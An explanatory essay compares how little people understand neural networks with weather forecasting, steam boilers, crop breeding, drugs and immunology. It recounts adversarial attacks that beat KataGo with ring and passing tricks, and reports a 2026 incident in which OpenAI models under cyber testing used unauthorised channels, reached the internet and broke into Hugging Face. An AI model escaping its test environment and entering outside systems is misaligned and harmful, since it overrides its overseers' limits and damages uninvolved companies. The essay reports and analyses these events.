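The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points under the rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, where KataGo chose each move without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before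 each move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker was so bad at Go that human amateurs could beat it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only a move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which is a very large advantage. People had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

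KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against a version with this defence, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developers' approach, continued for longer. In another, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different architecture, in case the old one was to blame. They trained new attackers against all of them:

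| Defence | How the new attacker won | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | The defender kept giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples of the attack (May 2024 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Different architecture | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

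The defences helped. The attacker that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, although another attacker still won 42% against a defender examining 65,536. Attacks also took more computing power to find, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But none of the three defences stopped an opponent who could adapt, and most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which human beginners can easily learn to avoid.

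The original ring attack exposed a kind of failure that people hadn't expected. By 2024 everybody in computer Go knew about rings, so new ring attacks were surprising only in their details, yet the programs kept losing to them. The two-stone attack was a new kind of attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so we can't simply apply these win rates to other systems. But the win rates are good evidence that a network can be far better than people on average and still fail in ways that no competent person would.

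### The Hugging Face incident

A more recent surprise involved real computer systems. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to use, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own, such as running programs. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

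OpenAI later reported that it had been testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with some of their usual safeguards reduced. Instead of working on the test's tasks, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, got access to the internet and entered other companies' systems. OpenAI described this as misaligned with the goals of the tasks, and attributed it mainly to an unreleased research model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

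This looks like a kind of result that the people running the test did not expect. In a test of hacking skill, the obvious results are that a model completes a task, partly completes it or fails. An attack on a real company that had nothing to do with the test is none of these. Knowing how often the models usually succeeded would not have helped anyone at Hugging Face prepare for such an attack.

The incident may have been foreseeable. People who worry about AI had long discussed systems breaking out of their test environments, and OpenAI had more specific evidence. It acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those signs were in the models' behaviour, so OpenAI could have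 acted on them without knowing how the models worked inside.

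## Weather

Meteorologists understand a good deal about weather, which 1a3orn lists first among the things that nobody understands but people are comfortable with anyway. In the nineteenth century, physicists worked out the main equations for how fluids such as air move, and forecasting centres now solve versions of them on supercomputers every day. Forecasts still become useless after a week or two, largely because small errors grow.

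### How small errors grow

The population formula from the previous section is enough to show the problem:

next x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The table follows two starting values that differ by one millionth:

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
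| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

On average the difference doubles at each step. Doubling it twenty times multiplies it by about a million, so after about twenty steps the two sequences are unrelated. This happens even though we know the formula exactly and it contains no randomness. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would let us predict only about ten more steps.

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in three equations that roughly describe a layer of fluid heated from below. Almost none of the solutions repeated, and all of them were unstable, so two indistinguishable states could develop into very different ones. Lorenz, a meteorologist, concluded that if there is any error in measuring such a system, an acceptable prediction of its exact state in the distant future "may well be impossible". Scientists now call this chaos,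 though Lorenz did not use the word in the paper (Science News, *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*).

Measurements of the atmosphere always contain some error. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) estimates the atmosphere's current state by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with an earlier short-range forecast, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). The estimate is very good but can't include every gust.

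The atmosphere is also harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors in its smallest motions grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that this is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last, and no improvement could extend it past a certain limit. Meteorologists have usually put this limit at about two weeks, but it is still in dispute, and *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) claims more than twice as long.

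### Forecasting with many runs

A single run of a weather model may go wrong, so forecasters run it many times from slightly different starting states, which is called an ensemble. If it rains in Leeds on Saturday in 35 runs out of 50, the chance of rain is about 70%. Forecasters can be fairly confident only when the runs stay close together.

The formula shows why it can be possible to predict probabilities when exact prediction fails. Nobody could measure a starting value well enough to predict x at step 1,000, but in the long run x is above 0.75 a third of the time. Lorenz likewise noted that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even though its details are not. In the previous section's terms, such a system is unpredictable in detail.

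Forecasters can check probabilities against what happens. An ensemble is well calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

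Ensembles can be overconfident. During the heatwave of July 2022, all 50 runs of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted temperatures for London that were too low, only 12 hours ahead, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) show in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*.

### Weather and trained networks compared

Weather and neural networks are hard to predict for nearly opposite reasons. Meteorologists know the laws of the atmosphere but can't measure its state well enough. A network's developers can read its state perfectly and, if they fix the random choices, rerun it exactly. When a network does something strange, they can rerun it on the same input, changing one word at a time. Meteorologists can test how a slightly warmer sea would have changed a past day's weather only in a simulation.

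The developers lack a higher-level description. A forecaster can explain Saturday's rain by saying that a cold front will push under warm, moist air, which will rise, cool and drop its water. This explanation is short, and it helps to predict what happens if the front arrives late. It looks much like the sparse causal graph that 1a3orn said nobody has for weather. In the thread under *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, 1a3orn also wrote, "We basically understand weather", and meant that people can understand a thing without such a graph. No one can trace every swirl inside a cloud, but a forecaster doesn't need to do that to know what sort of weather is coming. Researchers have few explanations this good for language models. Weather therefore seems to be a better example of something people understand but can't predict exactly than of something they are comfortable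 with despite not understanding it.

Weather also has no goals. The sea will come through a gap in a sea wall, but it doesn't search for one the way the programs that beat KataGo searched for its weaknesses. The weather doesn't react to forecasts either, and bringing an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains.

People have also watched the weather for millennia, and measured it with instruments for centuries, so they know nearly all the kinds of weather that can occur. A heatwave may beat the old record by several degrees, but everyone knew that heatwaves happen. The weather mostly surprises people in its details, and they can prepare for that with ensemble forecasts, storm drains and insurance. Neural networks often surprise people in this way too, but they have also produced unexpected kinds of behaviour, as when Pomerleau's network swerved at the bridge.

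Even people's comfort with weather depends on precautions. 1a3orn mentioned being comfortable on a plane, but airlines get detailed forecasts, steer around thunderstorms and cancel flights. Where precautions were inadequate, as in the 2003 European heatwave, many people died.

### When people change the weather

One reply to 1a3orn was that people did not create the weather and seem too careless when they do alter it. Deliberate attempts to change the weather are a good test of this.

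In October 1947, American researchers dropped dry ice into a hurricane off the southeastern coast of the United States to see what effect it would have. The hurricane turned and hit Georgia, and many people blamed the experiment. Meteorologists later found evidence that the storm had begun to turn before the flight, but nobody could rerun the storm without the ice to make sure. Thirty years later, governments agreed on a treaty that bans using weather modification as a weapon.

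The atmosphere was no more opaque after the flight than before it, but the hurricane researchers had now chosen to interfere with it without being able to predict what would happen. This supports the reply. AI developers are in a similar position, though they have the advantage of being able to try out a copy first.

Climate change, which people caused without meaning to, is making heatwaves and torrential rain worse, according to the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. Many people are alarmed by this, but opacity isn't the main reason. Scientists can explain in a few sentences how carbon dioxide traps heat, and that understanding allowed them to give a warning. So understanding a system can make it more frightening. Climate change also makes the record of past weather a less reliable guide, which matters for any forecasting method that learns only from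 that record.

### Neural networks that forecast the weather

Forecasters now use neural networks. A typical network takes in the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds that prediction back into the network. The network learns from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, often without being given any laws of physics.

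Several centres use such networks every day. ECMWF runs one alongside its physics-based system and announced upgrades to both in May 2026, according to Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026). The US weather agency, NOAA, has put three AI systems into operation, as Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. One of them produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing the older system needs. NOAA says these systems supplement its physics-based models.

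Researchers don't fully understand why the networks are so accurate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied two oddities. In a physics-based model, a tiny change to the starting state grows enormously within a day or two, but in the networks it grows slowly, so they lack the butterfly effect. The researchers also trained networks to work out earlier weather from later weather. This should be practically impossible, because processes such as friction destroy information about the past, and physics-based models quickly become unstable when run in reverse. Yet one network gave useful estimates up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

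Their explanation is that the training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A physics-based model has to deal with errors in those motions, while a network learns only their usual effect on larger-scale weather. They tested this on Pangu-Weather, a network that has versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version responded to small changes much more realistically, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Taking more steps also gives errors more chances to build up, so this test alone isn't decisive. But in a simplified system, networks trained on complete data forecast about seven times worse than those trained on coarse data.

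If this is right, a network can forecast better by being less realistic. A good score on ten-day forecasts is then weak evidence that the network has the physics right, and someone who wants to use it to project the climate of 2060 needs other evidence.

### Ordinary days and record-breaking ones

On ordinary days, the networks usually beat physics-based models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three networks with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, two of the three predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three predicted wind better.

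The researchers then looked only at records, when a place was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. HRES beat every network on these at nearly all ranges. The networks underestimated record heat, and their error grew as the temperature rose further above the old record, almost as if their forecasts had a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues think the networks do poorly on values absent from their training data, whereas the laws of physics that HRES uses still apply.

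Wessel and colleagues argue that much of this result comes from comparing two different kinds of forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 30°C or 40°C, with equal probability. A forecast of 35°C will be wrong by 5 degrees, for a squared error of 25. A forecast of 40°C will be either right or wrong by 10 degrees, for an average squared error of 50. Training on squared error therefore pushes a network towards 35°C, although that temperature won't occur. HRES is a single simulation, so it produces a value near 30°C or 40°C, and it does better than the network on days that turn out to be extreme.

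To make a fairer comparison, they tested two networks that produce ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They scored forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. The Brier scores and ratios in the table are for three days ahead:

| System | Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Records that occurred for each one forecast |
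|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Same, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

A perfectly calibrated system would have a 1 in the last column. The networks were close to 1, while the physics-based ensemble predicted too few records before statistical correction and too many after it.

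The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 620,000 and 800,000 heat records, counted by place and time, but only about 320,000 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used the other reconstruction, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the networks scored better again, by 7% and 10%. But about half of the records at those stations were hotter than every forecast in the networks' ensembles.

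Zhang and colleagues had expected networks that produce ensembles to have similar trouble predicting record-breaking weather, since they learn from the same past weather. But these networks predicted record heat in 2022 better than physics-based models did. This result covers only one year and one kind of weather, and Wessel and colleagues leave open how well such networks would predict unprecedented cyclones or rainfall. In a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models predict the paths of cyclones better than physics-based models but make larger errors in predicting their strength.

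### Why forecasters trust the networks

Forecasters can trust these networks without understanding them because they find out within days whether each forecast was right. One forecast a day for each of those 5,778 stations gives more than two million comparisons a year. Nearby stations share much of their weather, so the comparisons are not all independent, but forecasters would still soon notice if a network got worse. The networks also have the narrow job of predicting temperatures, winds and rainfall, and a faulty one produces a bad forecast that people can compare with a physics-based one.

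This kind of trust has little basis where outcomes are scarce. A centre can score forecasts for thousands of ordinary days but very few catastrophic storms, and nobody can score a forecast for 2060 until that year. Using several networks doesn't solve the problem, because those Zhang and colleagues tested tended to go wrong on the same events. The networks in daily use still depend on the older methods for their starting state, according to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*, although ECMWF is now testing forecasts made directly from observations.

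In heise online's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models*, Zhang advised that "for high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI". The later results on heat weaken the case for preferring physics-based models, but there is still a case for keeping both kinds. Aeon's *Our world is a black box* suggests that machine learning's success may lead people to see inexplicability as a truth about a complex world rather than a drawback. Forecasters have less reason than most to take that view, because they have equations that work and still use them.

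Most users of language models have nothing like this daily scoring. If a model drafts a contract with a bad clause, the mistake may come out years later in court, or never. The forecasters' example is encouraging for tasks where the right answer soon becomes obvious and there is another way to do the job when the network fails.

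## Building things before understanding them

Before forecasters relied on something that nobody could explain, people had used engines, crops and drugs for decades or centuries without knowing why they worked. Yet in April 2025, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* called the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". In a footnote, Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain among things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Most of his examples are not technologies, so his claim needs testing against some that are.

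### Steam engines and boilers

Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine in the early eighteenth century, more than a hundred years before physicists worked out thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work. Engineers were not completely ignorant in the meantime. James Watt, who greatly improved Newcomen's engine, knew the chemist Joseph Black, who told him about latent heat (the heat that water absorbs as it boils, without getting any hotter). Watt also knew what each part of his engine was for. He had no theory of how much work an engine could get out of a given amount of heat. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that there is a limit, which physicists now write as:

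greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero. A boiler at 180°C and a condenser at 40°C are at 453 and 313 degrees on that scale, so no engine running between them can turn more than 31% of the heat into work. Engineers could use this theory to work out how much more efficient an engine could become, and Rudolf Diesel started from it when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

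Ignorance about boilers was much more dangerous. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, told the story in a 1992 article, reprinted in the IEEE PSES *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Watt's engines used low-pressure steam, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and steamboats were soon blowing up. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

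Engineers added safety valves, which let out steam above a certain pressure, and lead plugs, which were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. The number of explosions continued to rise. Operators had an incentive to override these devices to get more work done, but Leveson also blames the engineers' poor understanding of what went on inside a boiler. The formula for the stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler shows how a working valve could fail to help:

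stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

A typical boiler on the western rivers of the United States was 42 inches across and made of iron a quarter of an inch thick. At a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the stress in the iron is 8,400 pounds per square inch. If rust eats away half the thickness, the stress doubles, but the safety valve stays shut because the pressure hasn't changed.

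Another common theory at the time was that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used government money to test such ideas, in part by blowing up boilers in a quarry. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, recount that the team disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers read the report, and the confusion lasted for at least another decade.

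Steamboat crews knew that explosions tended to follow low water in the boilers. Boats kept their fires burning at the dock, but the pump that fed the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft and stopped when the boat did. In the years before 1852, many owners installed a separate pump that kept running, which addressed one cause of explosions even though they didn't know why low water led to them.

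In 1852 Congress passed a law that reformed the engineering workforce, introduced new safety devices and created an inspection service, according to Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*. Leveson credits the law with reducing steamboat accidents. Langlois and colleagues agree that it had a dramatic initial effect, but argue that travel had been getting safer long before. Averaging their yearly figures for the western rivers gives:

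| Period | Deaths from boiler explosions per million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1830–39 | 0.29 |
| 1840–49 | 0.08 |
| 1850–52 | 0.12 |
| 1853–60 | 0.03 |

The risk fell by about three-quarters between the 1830s and the 1840s, when the only federal safety law was a weak one from 1838. It then stopped falling until the 1852 law. Passengers' total mileage grew about tenfold between 1832 and 1852, which helps explain why newspapers kept reporting disasters even as each journey got safer.

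The 1852 law didn't cover boilers on land. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had enforced strict standards. Engineers in both countries had access to the same science by then, so understanding boilers was not enough to prevent explosions. Catastrophic explosions are now extremely rare, but Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) describes many decades in which designers and operators learned mostly from accidents.

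### Selective breeding

Farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years knowing little more about heredity than that offspring tend to resemble their parents. They could not explain why a trait sometimes disappeared for a generation and then came back. Gregor Mendel worked out the reason by crossing peas in the 1860s, though hardly anyone noticed until 1900. A pea plant has two copies of each gene and passes on one of them at random. A seed is wrinkled only if it gets two copies for wrinkled seeds, so if each parent has one copy for round seeds and one for wrinkled seeds, the chance of a wrinkled seed is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Breeders who knew this could predict the results of a cross, and breeders today can choose seedlings by testing their DNA.

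Most failures of breeding are easy to see, like a crop that dies in a dry summer. But a commenter under *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* pointed out that new varieties can also be less nutritious and are occasionally toxic. In the 1960s American breeders released a potato called the Lenape, which made excellent crisps but turned out to contain too much of a natural poison. They withdrew it a few years later. Biologists understood heredity quite well by then, but the breeders couldn't tell from that knowledge what else they had changed.

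### Anaesthetics, aspirin and lithium

In October 1846 the dentist William Morton used ether to make a patient in Boston unconscious for surgery. Surgeons in London were using it before the end of the year. Researchers have since found several proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics act on, but they still don't agree on how this makes a person unconscious. The worst failures were obvious at once, because the patient's breathing or heart stopped. Anaesthesia has become far safer, mainly through better drugs, training and monitoring. Understanding has helped with particular dangers. Some people inherit a tendency to overheat, sometimes fatally, when they breathe certain anaesthetics. Doctors now know which genes are usually responsible, so they can test a patient's relatives and give those at risk a different anaesthetic.

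Bayer's chemists produced aspirin in 1897. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane found that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. Aspirin's failures were harder to spot than ether's. It had been in use for about eighty years before doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare but often fatal illness in children. Vane's discovery helped explain why aspirin can make the stomach bleed, since some prostaglandins protect the stomach lining. Drug companies used this knowledge to design painkillers meant to be gentler. One of them, Vioxx, went on sale in 1999, but its maker withdrew it five years later after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

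Lithium became a psychiatric drug because of a mistaken theory. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a substance in patients' urine caused mania. While testing this idea, he injected guinea pigs with a lithium compound, saw that they became calm, and tried lithium on patients, some of whom improved dramatically. Nobody is yet sure why it works, which makes it hard to design a safer substitute. The helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, so doctors regularly measure the level in patients' blood.

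These cases refute Amodei's claim if it means that people had never used a technology without knowing how it works. The claim is easier to defend if it is about technologies that are both poorly understood and used for many purposes. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works still knows what it is for, but nobody could list everything people use a language model for. Amodei's main contrast, with ordinary software, is sound.

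### Two classes of artefact

In a comment under *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, Byrnes sorts technologies by whether an expert can explain why they do a particular thing. An expert can usually do this without much trouble for a bridge or the core of the Linux operating system, but not for trained networks or other members of their class, such as crop varieties and most drugs.

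Boilers became less opaque as engineers learned why they burst, so a technology that is opaque now may not always be. Whether we understand a technology can also depend on what we ask about it. An engineer in 1830 could easily have explained why the piston moved, but not why the boiler exploded. Similarly, Gyges could explain why Claude could write a poem about bees, but not how it produced that particular poem.

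### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, AI researchers argued publicly about how much the lack of theory matters. In a talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, after winning an award, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had "become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He was mainly talking about how researchers build networks. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* distinguishes that concern from the black box problem in finished networks.

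One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a widely used method that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Recht, 2017), a follow-up to the talk, admitted that the speakers did not understand it, although it worked "amazingly well in practice". In another example, the order in which a computer added up numbers shouldn't have mattered, but because computers round their results, changing the order changed the total slightly, and this could lead training to a very different network. A third example turned out to be an ordinary bug, in which a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and made the software divide by zero.

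In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers almost always build things before theorists can explain them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He also thought that insisting on theory had already harmed machine learning. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed.

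LeCun is right that practice often comes before theory, but practice can be more or less careful. The Wright brothers flew without a complete theory of flight, but they first tested up to 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel. Rahimi asked for something similar in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He agreed that alchemical methods were important, but wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that would help everyone else learn from the people who were good at them. Recht also said that better experiments mattered more than extra mathematics. The two sides seem to have disagreed more about tone than about what researchers should do next. Neither was mainly arguing about danger, and the steam engine is a less comforting example there, since thousands of people died before engineers understood boilers.

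### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) proposed the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people use an answer that works and leave the explanation for later. Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, adapted it from technical debt, a programmers' term for the trouble that quick fixes cause later. He doesn't think people should always avoid intellectual debt, and says that only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

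He worries about letting the debt grow, partly because without a theory it is hard to tell when a system will stop working. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole.

Unexplained systems may also interact badly. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950, so nobody can test them all in advance. Zittrain gives an example from computing, in which two sellers were offering a biology book on Amazon for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. Each day one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Together these rules raised both prices by about 27% a day, enough to go from $50 to $1.7 million in about six weeks. Anyone could have understood either rule, so this is a poor example of opacity, but it shows that people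 can understand each part of a system without foreseeing what the parts will do together.

Zittrain also worries that easy answers will draw effort away from basic science. He suggests keeping a record of where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can look for explanations where a failure would do the most harm. Intellectual debt is much harder to measure than financial debt, though, since a borrower usually knows how much money is due.

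### When testing matters more than explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine relies on treatments doctors don't fully understand, and that doctors are right to value tested accuracy above explanation. Doctors know only some of the causes of most diseases, so a medical explanation can be convincing and wrong. Engineers can trust their explanations of a bridge because they know nearly all the causes that matter.

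London gives several examples. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. Researchers cut short a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A because the people taking them were getting more lung cancer and dying more often. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Vioxx, which chemists designed on the basis of a mechanism, is another example.

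London concludes that insisting on explainable AI can lead to avoidable deaths. If a black box finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a more understandable system finds 90, a hospital that chooses the second will miss five more tumours in every 100.

A well-known case seems to count against London's view. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could go home, some of them might have died. London replies that the prediction was accurate for patients who got the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who gets that care. This seems right, but somebody still has to notice the problem. Researchers noticed this one because a simpler model, trained on the same data, contained a rule about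 asthma that they could read.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider dispute, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. London also sets the condition that regulators limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. A network that looks for eye disease in scans can meet that condition. His argument gives much less support to the use of a general chatbot, because people use it for thousands of tasks on which nobody has tested it.

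### What made the ignorance tolerable

People who cite these precedents mostly choose successes. Lobotomy was also a treatment that nobody could properly explain. Its inventor won a Nobel Prize in 1949, and surgeons performed it on tens of thousands of people, leaving many of them permanently damaged. Four conditions helped make the better precedents tolerable, though few precedents met all four.

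An anaesthetist can limit the harm from a gas by turning it down, and aspirin harms only people who take it. AI developers can likewise restrict who uses a model and which tools it can reach. But an AI agent with internet access can affect people who never chose to use it, so the harm is limited only where the restrictions work.

Most of these technologies spread slowly. Growers need several seasons to produce enough seed to sell a new crop variety, and workshops had to build boilers one at a time. Ether spread quickly, and AI can too, because a company can release a model to millions of people in a day, although some start with a small group. Fast spread is worse when every copy has the same weakness. By 1970 most American maize shared a trait that made it vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, which destroyed about 15% of that year's crop.

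The technologies also behaved fairly consistently over time. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule that Bayer made in 1897, so more than a century of experience applies to it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed too, so experience with a model is a partial guide to how it will behave next week. But companies often replace their models within months and connect them to new tools, and then some of that experience no longer applies.

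Doctors adopted ether and aspirin without anything like a modern trial. In 1962, the United States began to require proof that new drugs work, after thalidomide, a sedative that its makers had promoted as safe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. AI companies now test their models before releasing them, but the United States does not require a regulator's approval to release a new language model, as it does to sell a new drug. Drug trials also mostly endanger the volunteers who take part, whereas OpenAI's models, while being tested, broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test.

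## The immune system

1a3orn also listed the immune system among the opaque things that people are comfortable with. The commenter who replied about the weather thought that doctors mostly interfere with it only as far as they understand it, and that going further may cause trouble. The oldest successful treatment in immunology seems to be a counterexample.

### Vaccination before immunology

In May 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner took fluid from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of James Phipps, an eight-year-old boy. Cowpox is a mild disease, and country people believed that anyone who had caught it was safe from smallpox, which killed up to three in ten of the people it infected. Some weeks later Jenner deliberately exposed James to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Nobody knew about viruses, and nearly a century passed before researchers discovered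 antibodies, the proteins in blood that stick to germs. By then doctors had vaccinated millions of people. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated.

Jenner didn't need a theory of how vaccination worked because it triggered a response that the body already had. Cowpox is similar enough to smallpox that defences against one also work against the other, and the body itself starts the response and winds it down. Doctors could also observe the results in each person. A sore formed on the arm within about a week if the vaccine had taken, and the next epidemic showed who was protected. Vaccination didn't have to be perfect to improve on the earlier practice of infecting people with material from smallpox sores, which killed one or two in every hundred.

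Ignorance still caused harm. The vaccine's protection wears off, but Jenner thought it lasted for life. Doctors often passed the vaccine from one person's arm to the next, and in 1861 this gave syphilis to dozens of children in Rivalta, Italy.

### What TGN1412 was meant to do

T cells are white blood cells that kill infected cells and direct other parts of the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to become fully active. One comes from a receptor that fits a fragment of a particular germ, and the other comes through CD28, a molecule on the cell's surface. TGN1412, an antibody developed by the German company TeGenero, could activate T cells through CD28 almost by itself, whichever germ their receptors fit.

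St. Clair's *The calm after the cytokine storm* describes two hopes for the drug. It might restore the T cells of people with a type of leukaemia. It might also multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells, and so treat autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body. A similar antibody had done this in rats without obvious harm.

TeGenero then tested TGN1412 on macaque monkeys, giving them weekly doses of up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The monkeys stayed healthy. Their blood showed moderate rises in a few cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other, but no significant rise in two of the most inflammatory ones. For the first human trial, the company chose a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' highest dose. British and German regulators approved the trial.

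### The trial

On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men took part in the trial at a private research unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two received salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), by the doctors who later treated the six, describes what happened. Each infusion took a few minutes, and staff started a new one every ten minutes, so the eighth began about 70 minutes after the first. The earliest severe headache came 50 minutes after an infusion. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the first volunteer was already ill when staff gave the drug to the last, which fits these times.

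Within an hour, the median level of one inflammatory cytokine had risen more than 600-fold. The men had pain, vomiting and diarrhoea, then fevers of about 40°C, and after roughly four hours their blood pressure fell. Within eight hours their blood had lost about 97% of its lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells. One man needed a ventilator after 12 hours, and by 16 hours all six were in intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys.

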